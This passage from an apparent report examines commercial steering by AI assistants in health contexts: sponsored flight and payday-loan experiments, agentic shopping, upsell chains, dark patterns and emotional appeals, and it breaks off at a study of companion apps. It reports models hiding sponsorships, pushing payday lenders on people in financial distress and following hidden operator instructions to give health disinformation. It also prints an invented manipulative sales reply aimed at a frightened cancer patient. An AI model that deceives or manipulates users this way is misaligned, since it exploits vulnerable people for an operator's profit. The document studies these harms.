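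### Interrupted purchases and missing information

In the second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper, unsponsored flight and asked to book it. Every model mentioned the sponsored flight in at least some replies. The ranges below come from Wu and colleagues' results tables, which differ in places from the paper's abstract and introduction. They span income levels and, where tested, replies with and without reasoning. The last three columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

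| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out the price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 31–99% | 53–77% | 0–49% | 61–76% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 31–94% | 11–19% | 6–47% | 74–96% |

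The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers. The problems were in what the models emphasized and what they left out, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the user wanted, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok was more open about the sponsor but nearly always promoted the sponsored flight. The exact rates for undisclosed sponsorship are uncertain because another language model graded the replies, and different graders can reach very different results on the same replies.

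Mentioning an alternative can help the user, but in this experiment the alternative was a similar flight at about twice the price.

Undisclosed sponsorship may mislead people more in a chatbot than in a search engine, because they don't expect it there. In the survey *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, participants considered chatbots less biased and less favourable to advertisers than search engines, though they did not trust chatbots significantly more overall. The survey predates ads in ChatGPT, so people may have become warier since.

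### Promoting harmful loans

Wu and colleagues used different settings for the last two conflicts. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem and the operator's sponsors sold study services. Every model tried to solve the problem, but many also mentioned a sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned one in 25 percent of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47 percent, while the GPT models never did.

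In the other setting, the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt instructed the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The user described one of five urgent needs for money and asked what to do. In the one medical case, the user couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother.

Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100 percent when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1 percent of replies. The paper gives no separate rate for the insulin question.

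At least two differences between the experiments could explain why this result appears to conflict with the Mount Sinai finding that advertisements did not clearly move models towards unsuitable drugs. An operator's instruction favoured the lenders, while the drugs were only advertised. The models in the drug experiment also chose from a list that included good treatments, whereas someone who needs cash today may have no good option.

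Neither experiment tested an operator's instruction to promote an unsuitable medical product, which is probably the greater danger for patients. Models may not reliably refuse such an instruction. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) cites a test in which hidden system instructions led general-purpose models to give health disinformation in 88 of 100 responses. The test involved no commercial sponsor, but it shows that models can follow an operator's harmful instructions even on medical subjects.

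### Weighing the user's money against the operator's

A model might recommend a sponsored product because it tends to follow instructions, because the operator would earn a lot, or because the user could easily afford it. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1, 10 and 20 percent and the user's funds between 400 and 200,000 dollars. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models a choice between two options.

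The user's benefit from a product is its value V minus its cost c as a share of the user's wealth w, or V − c/w. The company earns the commission rate r times the price, on top of a base profit that is the same for both products. If s is the sponsored product and n the ordinary one, the log-odds of recommending s are

α + β[(Vₛ − Vₙ) − (cₛ − cₙ)/w] + γrcₛ

Log-odds of zero mean a 50 percent chance, and higher values mean a higher chance. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its weight on the user's benefit, and γ is its weight on the commission. The researchers treated the two flights as equally valuable, so Vₛ − Vₙ is zero and the flights differ only in money.

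The compression sleeves differ in price by 45 dollars, and the commission is 9 dollars. The extra cost is 9% of the woman's wealth if she has 500 dollars but only 0.09% if she has 50,000, so it counts a hundredth as much.

Suppose an assistant has the invented weights α = 0, β = 10 and γ = 0.05. For the poorer woman, the log-odds are −0.9 + 0.45 = −0.45, which gives a 39 percent chance that the assistant recommends the expensive sleeve. For the richer woman, they are about 0.44, which gives a 61 percent chance. If the baseline tendency alone would instead produce a sponsored recommendation 93 percent of the time, even the poorer woman would have an 89 percent chance of hearing about the expensive sleeve first. The researchers rescaled costs and commissions before fitting, so their own weights cannot be used directly in a calculation in dollars.

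The estimated baseline for GPT-5.1 was 93 percent when it answered directly and 33 percent when it reasoned first. Most models responded to the user's costs, but few responded consistently to the commission. The regression leaves much unexplained, however. Its measure of fit was below 0.11 for most models, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The models tended to favour the sponsor whether the commission was 1 percent or 20, so they seem to have been mostly following the prompt's instruction rather than calculating the operator's profit. A cap on commissions for medical products would therefore have little effect on the answers of a model that already has such an instruction, though it would give operators less reason to write one.

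The assumption of equal value is harder to defend for medical products than for flights. If the expensive sleeve fits the woman's arm badly, Vₛ − Vₙ is negative, and an assistant acting for her should weigh that heavily however much money she has. The flight experiment cannot show how models would make that trade-off.

### Asking for a neutral table

A user can choose how to phrase her question, even though she cannot change the system prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Andreas Maier and colleagues tested whether the phrasing helps. They first repeated the flight experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were also in the original study, and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17 to 81 percent.

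Maier and colleagues also replicated the effect of wealth. At a 1 percent commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight 15 percent of the time to users with $500 and 93 percent of the time to users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20 percent made little difference. They present their baseline for this model, 0.81, as a close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The original is a probability, while 0.81 is a log-odds value equal to a probability of about 69 percent, so the baseline replicated less closely than the pattern did.

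The team then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table gives the average share of sponsored recommendations.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
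| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The user's request for a table brought GPT-4o's rate to zero. A system prompt from the operator telling it to serve only the customer lowered the rate less, from 45 to 26 percent.

But the table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. The successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open-weight models that rule worked almost as well without the table. Price is a sensible way to choose between two similar flights. To use that rule for a compression garment, the woman would also have to know which size and pressure are acceptable, and that may be what she is asking the assistant.

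A frightened patient who is worrying about what the swelling means may not think to ask for a neutral table. She would first have to suspect that the assistant favours sponsors, which its answers may well not disclose. Even if she asks, the table can include only the products available to the model. In the experiment, the prompt included both flights, but a shop's assistant that searches a catalogue of sponsored sleeves could compare them neutrally and still show her only sponsored products.

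Maier and colleagues make a similar point about people in financial distress, who cannot shop around. They did not try the four requests on the loan question, where 95.8 percent of replies from the open-weight models and all 200 replies from the OpenAI models counted as promoting a payday lender. These totals are probably somewhat too high, because the software counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise figure.

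The request still takes little effort to try, and the patient doesn't need to think of it herself. A relative could type it for her, or a patient organisation could include it in its advice on using chatbots, along with the medical requirements a suitable product must meet.

### Comparison with web search

Patients who distrust chatbots may turn to a search engine, but search engines also have plenty of commercial material. In *Accuracy of Large Language Model Responses Versus Internet Searches for Common Questions*, Tan, Sng and Lee (2025) compared GPT-4o with Google on 17 questions about weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. One question was whether someone of normal weight could take semaglutide before a wedding. For each question, they collected three chatbot answers and the top three search results, and two obesity specialists rated them from 1 to 5.

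GPT-4o scored 3.91 for objectivity and Google's search results scored 3.36. Some of the pages in Google's results advertised compounded semaglutide, which pharmacies mix themselves, or cosmetic treatments for facial changes after weight loss. The two did not differ significantly in safety or agreement with medical guidelines. Google's results were more up to date than GPT-4o's answers on some subjects, including fertility and suicide risk.

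This is fair but not strong evidence that a chatbot without advertising can be less commercial than the open web. Two of the paper's authors rated the answers and could see which came from the chatbot. The difference in objectivity was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of six comparisons. Their objectivity score also covered bias against any condition, device or group of people, so it doesn't directly measure commercial influence.

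Tan and colleagues also used the basic version of GPT-4o, with no sponsor or advertisement in the prompt. The Simon Fraser University study of stem cell questions, in which many links led to businesses selling treatments, gives a less favourable picture of chatbots that cite web pages. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot may avoid web marketing when it answers from its training but repeat some of it when it searches.

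Wójcik and colleagues searched the literature in July 2026 for tests of commercial steering in health chatbots. They found five sources with direct evidence on health answers, interfaces or users' interactions, and none showed an assistant favouring products that earn money for its owner. The Mount Sinai study appeared later and fills part of the gap, but the researchers supplied the advertisements themselves. Wójcik and colleagues also warn against assuming that an effect will be the same size in different sectors, so Grok's 83 percent for flights cannot be used to predict a figure for compression sleeves.

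### Brand preferences without a sponsor

An answer without advertisements is not necessarily neutral. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* whose senior author is Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University. Five leading models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and substantially raised the cost of medicines in a simulation.

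Nobody had paid for these recommendations. A likely explanation is that well-known brands appear more often in the models' training text, partly because of years of marketing. If so, the 35 percent in the Mount Sinai experiment may already partly reflect past advertising, and the paired test measures only the added effect of one more advertisement.

The wording of a question can also change what models recommend. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 41 models on 19 mental health cases, with questions written from the perspective of a clinician, caregiver or patient. The models generally recommended treatments they also rated highly. But when the question asked for a particular type of treatment, such as a procedure, they more often named options they rated as poor first choices. An advertisement that persuades a patient to ask about a procedure could therefore lead to a worse answer, even if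 the advertisement is never part of the model's input.

None of these experiments tracked what patients went on to buy. Some evidence from outside advertising suggests that a slant in a chatbot's advice can affect real care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a randomised study in which patients could use a chatbot before outpatient visits. Developers had trained such models to be cautious about recommending specific treatments, and the findings suggest that this caution carried over into clinical decisions. A commercial slant could carry over in the same way, though patients in that study had a doctor to check the advice before treatment. Someone buying a compression sleeve or a supplement through an assistant may have no such check.

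## Upselling and steering when the assistant can book or buy

An assistant that can book or buy things can influence a patient's choice without changing its advice. Suppose the woman with the swollen arm asks two assistants what to do, and both rightly tell her to have a clinician look at it, but one also adds a button that books a video visit at a clinic the assistant's owner runs, with her name, payment card and symptoms already filled in. The button makes that clinic much easier to reach than any other, including the hospital that treated her cancer.

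### The advice and the next step

Wójcik and colleagues separate the content of an answer from its pathway. Content covers which options the assistant names and how it describes them. The pathway covers what the user can do next and how much effort each option takes, which depends on factors like the number of steps, the default choice and whether payment details are already entered. An assistant can describe four treatments fairly and still attach a price and a purchase button to only one.

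Wójcik and colleagues describe three invented assistants that respond to a question about weight-loss medicines in the same words, saying that several options exist and that the user should consult a clinician. The first links to independent guidance and sells nothing. The second offers a consultation with its owner's clinicians, but discloses the connection and shows outside clinics just as prominently. The third shows a price, a pre-filled purchase and one-tap booking for one option, and leaves the user to search for outside providers. A reviewer who read only the text would rate all three alike. Wójcik and colleagues don't claim that any real assistant works like the third.

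An assistant can also accidentally pair sound advice with a link to an unsafe seller. Wójcik and colleagues cite an audit of AI search tools in which medically appropriate answers appeared with links to illegal online pharmacies. In one case, the text and the link conflicted on safety. The audit did not concern commercial favouritism, but a patient who trusted the text could still have bought from an illegal pharmacy.

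A button for the owner's clinic may help patients, and it is not proof of steering. Linked services can shorten the time to treatment and make it easier to keep taking a medicine, and some patients who would never get round to phoning a clinic will press a button. Wójcik and colleagues use the term "justified integration" when clinical or practical reasons, such as price, insurance cover or location, explain why the in-house option is easier. Only a difference in ease that those reasons don't explain calls for investigation, and even that doesn't establish intent. LUX MED, the Polish company behind the research, provides care itself, so it has an interest in how people judge such links.

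Research on older forms of integration is mixed. Wójcik and colleagues cite evidence that common ownership of hospitals and doctors' practices is associated with changes in where patients are referred and how much their care costs. They also cite a study that found Amazon barely favoured its own products in its marketplaces.

### Assistants that can already book or sell

Several companies now run assistants with such buttons. The table relies mainly on the companies' own descriptions, which are good evidence of what the assistants can do but not of how often they propose a sale.

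| Assistant | What the user can book or buy | Who owns the seller | How easily the user can go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Health AI | Clinician visits, prescription renewals, health products | Amazon owns the clinics, the pharmacy and the shop | Free choice of pharmacy, but visits are with Amazon's clinicians |
| Alexa for Shopping | Products from Amazon's shop and some others | Amazon and independent sellers | A link to the other shop, or for some products Amazon buys there |
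| Clinics' phone agents on Amazon software | Appointments and refills | The clinic the patient called | The patient has already chosen the clinic |
| ChatGPT shopping results | Merchants' products | Independent merchants | The user pays through each merchant's own checkout |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Purchases on websites that accept AI agents | Independent merchants | Depends on which websites accept agents |

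Amazon Health AI, a chatbot first offered to members of Amazon's One Medical clinics, is the clearest case of one company owning every step, including the assistant, the clinic and the store. According to Amazon, the assistant can connect a user to a One Medical clinician by message, video or in person, help renew a prescription, and recommend Amazon.com products on request. With permission, it reads the user's medical records, and it can also access relevant purchases, such as vitamins or blood pressure monitors.

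How easily a patient can use a provider outside Amazon depends on what she needs. For a prescription, Amazon offers "the pharmacy of your choice" alongside its own. For a consultation, Health AI connects her directly to One Medical, but Amazon describes no similar connection to an outside primary care doctor. Amazon does work with a few hospital groups, such as Rush and Cleveland Clinic, on specialist care. A woman with new swelling after breast cancer may do best to call the nurse who knows her history, but Health AI may not offer a direct way to reach that nurse.

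Price also favours the in-house visit. Eligible members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, get up to five free message consultations for more than 30 conditions, from urinary infections to hair loss and "anti-aging skin care". Other visits of this kind cost $29 each. This saves money for people who can't afford a doctor, and it also brings patients to a company that can sell them the treatment. Pennic (2026) reports in *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States* that One Medical now offers weight-loss care with GLP-1 drugs, the group that includes Wegovy and Ozempic, for $39 by chat or $59 by video in 48 states, with delivery by Amazon Pharmacy.

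Amazon's virtual visits nearly tripled in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and most now start through its assistant, Health AI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026). Pharmacy customers rose by more than 60 percent in the year to the third quarter. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the assistant rather than from free visits or demand for weight-loss drugs, or whether patients needed the care or would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Amazon says it does not use protected health information from its clinics and pharmacy for advertising or to market general merchandise.

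Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, replaced Rufus in May, and people can also use it for medical products. Its answers appear by default in the shop's search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), whereas users had to click an icon to open Rufus. Amazon combines what customers tell Alexa on their home devices with their shopping history, so a question asked aloud at home can later inform a recommendation in the app. The assistant can add items to the basket on a recurring schedule for the customer to review. It can also complete a purchase by itself if the customer has asked it to buy something when the price falls to a set level.

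The assistant also shows products that Amazon doesn't stock. For some of them, a feature called Buy for Me places the order with the other shop using the customer's Amazon payment details. Amazon reports that Buy for Me grew from 65,000 products to more than half a million. Some retailers have complained that they never agreed to take part and that customers could order items the retailers didn't have, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*.

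A clinic's own booking agent raises fewer concerns. In November Amazon's cloud business announced software that lets clinics answer routine calls with AI agents, which can book appointments and handle refills outside office hours. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, quotes an Amazon director saying that these routine matters make up as much as 60 percent of patients' calls. The caller has already picked the clinic, so the agent mostly saves her time on hold, though it could still suggest an unnecessary visit.

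Less is known about the chatbots of telehealth companies, which sell consultations and prescriptions online. General Medicine, a related business, is an online marketplace where people can compare care, see prices before they buy and get guidance from a licensed clinician. *General Medicine banks $120M backed by a16z, Eli Lilly and Mercy Health* (Landi, 2026) reports that the drug maker Eli Lilly is among its investors. Lilly sells weight-loss drugs and could gain if the marketplace favoured them, but its investment is not evidence that this happens.

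### Checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has changed its approach to checkout twice in little more than a year. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving the chat and charged merchants a fee on each purchase. OpenAI said that products with Instant Checkout got no preference in the results, Marketing Dive reported at the time. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI considered whether each one had Instant Checkout, along with price and quality. A compression sleeve would therefore have ranked no higher among other products because of Instant Checkout, but a shop that offered it might have ranked above others selling the same sleeve.

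OpenAI pulled back from Instant Checkout in March 2026. Its *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* said that the feature had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. Sales had also been poor. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart's customers completed purchases inside ChatGPT about a third as often as those who followed a link to Walmart's website.

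So a shorter route to a purchase doesn't always increase sales. People may have distrusted a new way of paying, or wanted to see the product page first. But when Amazon customers explored products with the newer Alexa+, they made three times as many purchases on the device as with the older Alexa. Neither comparison was a controlled experiment or concerned health products, and Alexa+ differs from the older version in much more than its checkout.

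In November OpenAI returned to payments with a tool for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how agents can pay websites without seeing the user's card details. The user approves the purchase, and every payment goes through a security check. The first users are US subscribers to the Pro plan. The approval step should stop an agent from buying a skin cream the user doesn't want. It protects less against a poor choice between two sleeves, because the user may see only the one the agent chose.

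### From one sleeve to a subscription

An upsell can build over several steps that each seem small. In the invented example, the woman asks for the 45-dollar sleeve and ends up spending 275 dollars.

1. **The dearer substitute.** The assistant shows the 90-dollar sleeve with a "buy" button and mentions the 45-dollar one only in the text. She takes the one with the button and spends an extra 45 dollars. Wu and colleagues found that models can bring up a sponsor's product even after the user has chosen another.
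2. **The bundle.** The assistant offers the sleeve with a washing kit and a tube of skin cream for 115 dollars. Separately they would cost 130. The discount is genuine, but it saves her money only if she wanted the extras, and she spends another 25 dollars.
3. **The default subscription.** The bundle includes a monthly delivery of the cream at 20 dollars unless she removes it. She is tired and doesn't notice. After six more deliveries she has paid 120 dollars.
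4. **The obstructed cancellation.** She tries to stop the deliveries, but the seller wants a phone call and then an email, and sends two more tubes in the meantime. That costs her 40 dollars.

Of the 230 dollars she spends beyond her original request, 160 go to the subscription, although she thought most carefully about the sleeve. If the 10 percent commission applies to every payment, the operator earns 27.50 dollars rather than 9 for the expensive sleeve alone. An operator paid this way has a reason to care more about the subscription than the sleeve.

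Some of these offers could be useful. Dry skin is a problem for people with lymphoedema, and a regular delivery saves someone with a painful arm a trip to the shop.

A conversation can make it less clear what a customer has agreed to. A pre-ticked box on a web page is at least visible, and a regulator can save a screenshot of it. In a chat, the assistant may describe a bundle in a paragraph, ask whether to go ahead and treat "yes" as agreement to everything in the bundle. Someone who answers by voice has no page to look back at. If the customer then pays through the merchant's own checkout, the assistant may be unable to cancel a subscription included in the purchase.

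An assistant could also make cancelling easier. According to Amazon, customers can tell Alexa for Shopping to skip a subscription's next delivery or switch deliveries to every three months, and can ask when a membership renews. If the woman could stop the cream by saying so, the last step would take her almost no effort.

### What telehealth sellers did without an assistant

Telehealth companies were accused of hiding costs and obstructing cancellations even without chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has settled two such cases with companies that sold to patients.

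Cerebral sold online mental health care by subscription and promised that customers could "cancel anytime". According to the FTC, cancelling took several steps and often several days, and Cerebral kept charging people while it delayed their requests. These delays cost customers millions of dollars. Cerebral introduced an easier cancellation button in April 2020. Cancellations rose, and the FTC alleges that Cerebral removed the button after two weeks on the orders of its then chief executive, Kyle Robertson.

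The button changed how hard it was to leave but not the care or the price, so some customers had probably kept paying only because it was hard to stop. The rise in cancellations doesn't reliably measure how many, because it may have included people who would soon have left anyway. A cancellation process that takes several days may be a larger obstacle for patients with depression or severe anxiety than for most other customers.

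Cerebral agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million, including nearly $5.1 million for partial refunds, and to provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC later sent the refunds, averaging about $125, to 40,249 people who had asked to cancel but were still charged. The FTC also alleged that Cerebral had passed sensitive data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies it used for advertising, such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Robertson did not join the settlement.

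NextMed sold weight-loss programmes built around GLP-1 drugs. It advertised monthly fees of $138 or $188 as covering medication, consultations and laboratory tests, according to *FTC Settles with NextMed over Deceptive Pricing, Hidden Material Terms* by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The FTC alleged that these prices left out the drug and the tests that determined whether a customer could have it. Foley & Lardner's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* describes another advertisement that offered "only $79 for your first month".

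The FTC also alleged that NextMed hid membership commitments, used fake testimonials, charged people without their informed consent and was slow to process cancellations and refunds. According to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a Shot at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* (2025), the complaint also alleged that NextMed knew customers wanted to cancel because the price did not include the drug, and still made cancelling difficult. Under the final order, the company and its two principals must pay $150,000, disclose important terms before customers pay, obtain informed consent before billing and offer a simple way to cancel.

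The allegations in both cases concern websites, advertisements and billing, not AI assistants, but they are still the best evidence here of how a health business can profit from the later steps of the sleeve example. An assistant that repeated NextMed's advertised price in its own words would have passed on the same error, and the patient might have trusted it more.

### Agents that choose what to buy

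A patient may also ask an agent to choose and order a good compression sleeve. The page the agent reads then matters more than any sales talk. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what influences such choices. The shop had eight categories, such as toothpaste, fitness watches and washing machines, and displayed eight real products in each, in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at the page and chose one product for a typical person.

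The researchers randomly changed the order of the products, their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and which ones carried a tag such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because they assigned all these at random, the differences in the agents' choices reflect the changes and not the quality of the products. They then gave each product a score:

U = position + tags + a·ln(price) + b·(rating) + c·ln(reviews) + the product's own appeal

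The probability that the agent picks product j is exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ), where the sum covers all eight products. A product's chance depends on how its score compares with the others. The next table shows how that chance changes for a product that starts in the bottom row at 10 percent. The last line is approximate because it combines the researchers' separate estimates for the top row and the sponsored tag.

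| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise its rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move to the top row and add a "Sponsored" tag | about 25% | about 20% | about 11% |

All three agents were slightly less likely to choose a product with a sponsored tag. Drug advertisements had the opposite effect in the Mount Sinai experiment, where models chose the advertised drug more often, but those advertisements also described the drug's benefits, while the tag only disclosed a payment. Sellers buy sponsored listings mainly to get a better position, and for Claude and GPT-4.1 the benefit of a better position far outweighed the penalty for the tag.

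The estimates can be applied to the two sleeves, though the shop sold no medical products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and doubling the price subtracted 1.623 × ln 2, or about 1.125. If the sleeves differed only in price, Claude would choose the 90-dollar one about a quarter of the time. If the 90-dollar sleeve were in the top row and the cheaper one below it, that would rise to 52 percent. A sponsored tag would lower it only to 49 percent. Gemini was less sensitive to the row and more sensitive to price, and would still usually choose the cheaper sleeve.

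The agents also made simple mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. When one was rated slightly higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 percent of trials. Larger differences reduced these errors, and the newer models followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand almost perfectly. A patient who states the size and pressure she needs may therefore get a better result than one who asks for "a good sleeve".

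Telling the agent to ignore position hardly reduced its effect. When the researchers also told it to prioritize price, it paid more attention to price and less to the "Overall Pick" tag, but position still had some effect. The effect also persisted when they replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the cause wasn't simply the way the models read images.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Wording that leads an agent to choose a medical product may have little to do with whether it suits the patient.

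These were 2025 models, and the exact figures should not be applied to current agents. Even a single update could change the pattern. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. The test also left out product pages, where an agent might have found a reason to choose differently. Wu and colleagues' later experiments with sponsored flights tested advice, not purchases, and used an operator's instruction instead of a tag. Together, the results suggest that a company running both the shop and the assistant could influence a purchase through the instructions, the order of the products or the badges it awards. The patient may see none of these when the agent asks her to approve the purchase.

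## Emotional appeals to ill and recovering people

An assistant can rank products fairly and describe them accurately, and still sell a patient something she doesn't need by appealing to her emotions. Advertisers have long done this, but an assistant can ask the patient what frightens her instead of having to guess.

Such a sale takes three steps. The assistant asks the woman with the swollen arm what worries her most, and she says she lies awake wondering whether the cancer is back. It then repeats the fear in sympathetic words, which makes her feel understood but keeps her thinking about it. Finally, it offers a product as relief. She is now paying to feel less afraid, and 90 dollars may seem cheap for that. A good nurse would ask the same question and show the same sympathy, so a reviewer could not spot the technique from the first two steps alone.

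An assistant may also infer a user's fears without asking about them. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, then used this profile to choose ads and work them into its answers. In an experiment with 179 people, about half of those who had an advertising label on their screen still noticed no ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than ad-free ones, but called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. The experiment did not involve patients, but it suggests that a frightened user could easily mistake a sales message for kindness.

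### Two versions of the sleeve recommendation

Both invented replies below follow the same remark about lying awake. The sentences in bold differ.

| Informative reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| I'm sorry the swelling is keeping you awake. | I'm sorry the swelling is keeping you awake. |
| A compression sleeve can help to control it. | A compression sleeve can help to control it. |
| Both of these come in the size and pressure you need. | Both of these come in the size and pressure you need. |
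| **They work equally well, so I'd choose the one at 45 dollars.** | **After all you've been through, you deserve better than the cheapest one.** |
| **A sleeve can't show whether the cancer is back, but your clinic can check, and new swelling is a good reason to call.** | **You told me you lie awake wondering whether the cancer is back.** |
| **If the arm turns hot or red, call the same day, because that can mean an infection.** | **Many women wish they had acted before the swelling became permanent.** |
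| **There's no hurry to order.** | **Order the 90-dollar sleeve and the monthly cream now, and you can finally rest.** |

The manipulative reply contains little that is false. She did say that she lies awake, and untreated lymphoedema can become permanent. The reply deceives through the order of its sentences, which suggests that a sleeve and a cream have something to do with whether the cancer returns. It also leaves out the call to the clinic, which could settle her fear and would lose the seller only the sale of the cream.

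### Where empathy ends

A usable test for an assistant's emotional appeal is whether a well-informed nurse who earned nothing from the sale would say the same thing to the patient at that point. If so, the appeal is empathy or an honest warning, however strongly it affects the patient. The assistant is exploiting the patient if the sale is the only reason for the appeal.

The warning about a hot, red arm is probably the most alarming sentence in either reply, but it is clearly acceptable. The sentence about women who wish they had acted sooner is harder to judge. A nurse might well say it to a patient who refuses all treatment, but this patient is already asking for a sleeve, so the sentence can only influence which one she buys and how fast.

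Reviewers of real transcripts can make the test more concrete by checking whether the product reduces the danger the assistant just raised, and whether the reply mentions a cheaper or free way to do the same. They can also check how the assistant responds when the patient says no. If it was warm until she declined the cream and then sounds hurt, it was using the warmth to sell.

The test works less well over long periods. An assistant could chat kindly with a lonely patient every evening for a month before recommending anything, and each message would pass. The test is also hard to apply when a true warning also promotes a sale. If a clinic's own assistant tells the woman to have her arm examined today, the nurse might agree. The assistant would be wrong, however, to let her believe that only its clinic can examine it.

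### Shame and obstruction in ordinary purchases

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran the best experiments on pressure in online sales, though not with patients or chatbots. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, they told participants they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then varied the steps needed to decline it. In the control group, 11 percent kept the plan, compared with 26 percent of those who faced mild dark patterns and 42 percent of those who faced aggressive ones, according to slides on the website of California's privacy regulator (CPPA, 2022).

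Counting people who quit the experiment as refusals lowers the last figure to 37 percent, which suggests that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group quit. Unlike the mild design, the aggressive one also provoked a strong backlash, so the mild one is more attractive to a company that wants to keep its customers.

Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, found little sign of such differences. They asked UK participants to review the website of an invented investment service, then offered them the chance to invest at least £10. Those who accepted reached a payment page, where they could still cancel. The final sample was 2,252 participants, after exclusions for incomplete responses and similar problems.

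| How the offer treated refusal | Accepted the offer | Went on to choose an amount |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording and buttons | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Language that shamed people for refusing | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| Two screens with no way to decline | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| A faint grey "reject" button | 70.5% | 15.1% |

Shaming offers had a smaller effect than a grey button, and at the payment page they no longer differed significantly from neutral offers at the 5 percent level. Zac and colleagues found only weak evidence that age, income or education changed people's susceptibility. They suspect that participants in the earlier experiment did not really expect to pay, since price hardly affected their choices.

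Zac and colleagues did not include illness among the traits they compared, so their results cannot show whether patients give in to emotional appeals more often than other people. But if susceptibility is fairly even across the population, the bigger problem for patients may be the consequences of giving in. A healthy person shamed into a £10 investment loses little, whereas a patient may buy a supplement that interferes with treatment.

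People also had a second chance to think at the payment page, and most of them backed out. An assistant that already has the patient's card details can remove that chance.

### Guilt and curiosity when a user says goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of them reply when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the users, although the paper's abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells". The model exchanged four messages with the app before the researchers sent a standard goodbye and recorded the reply.

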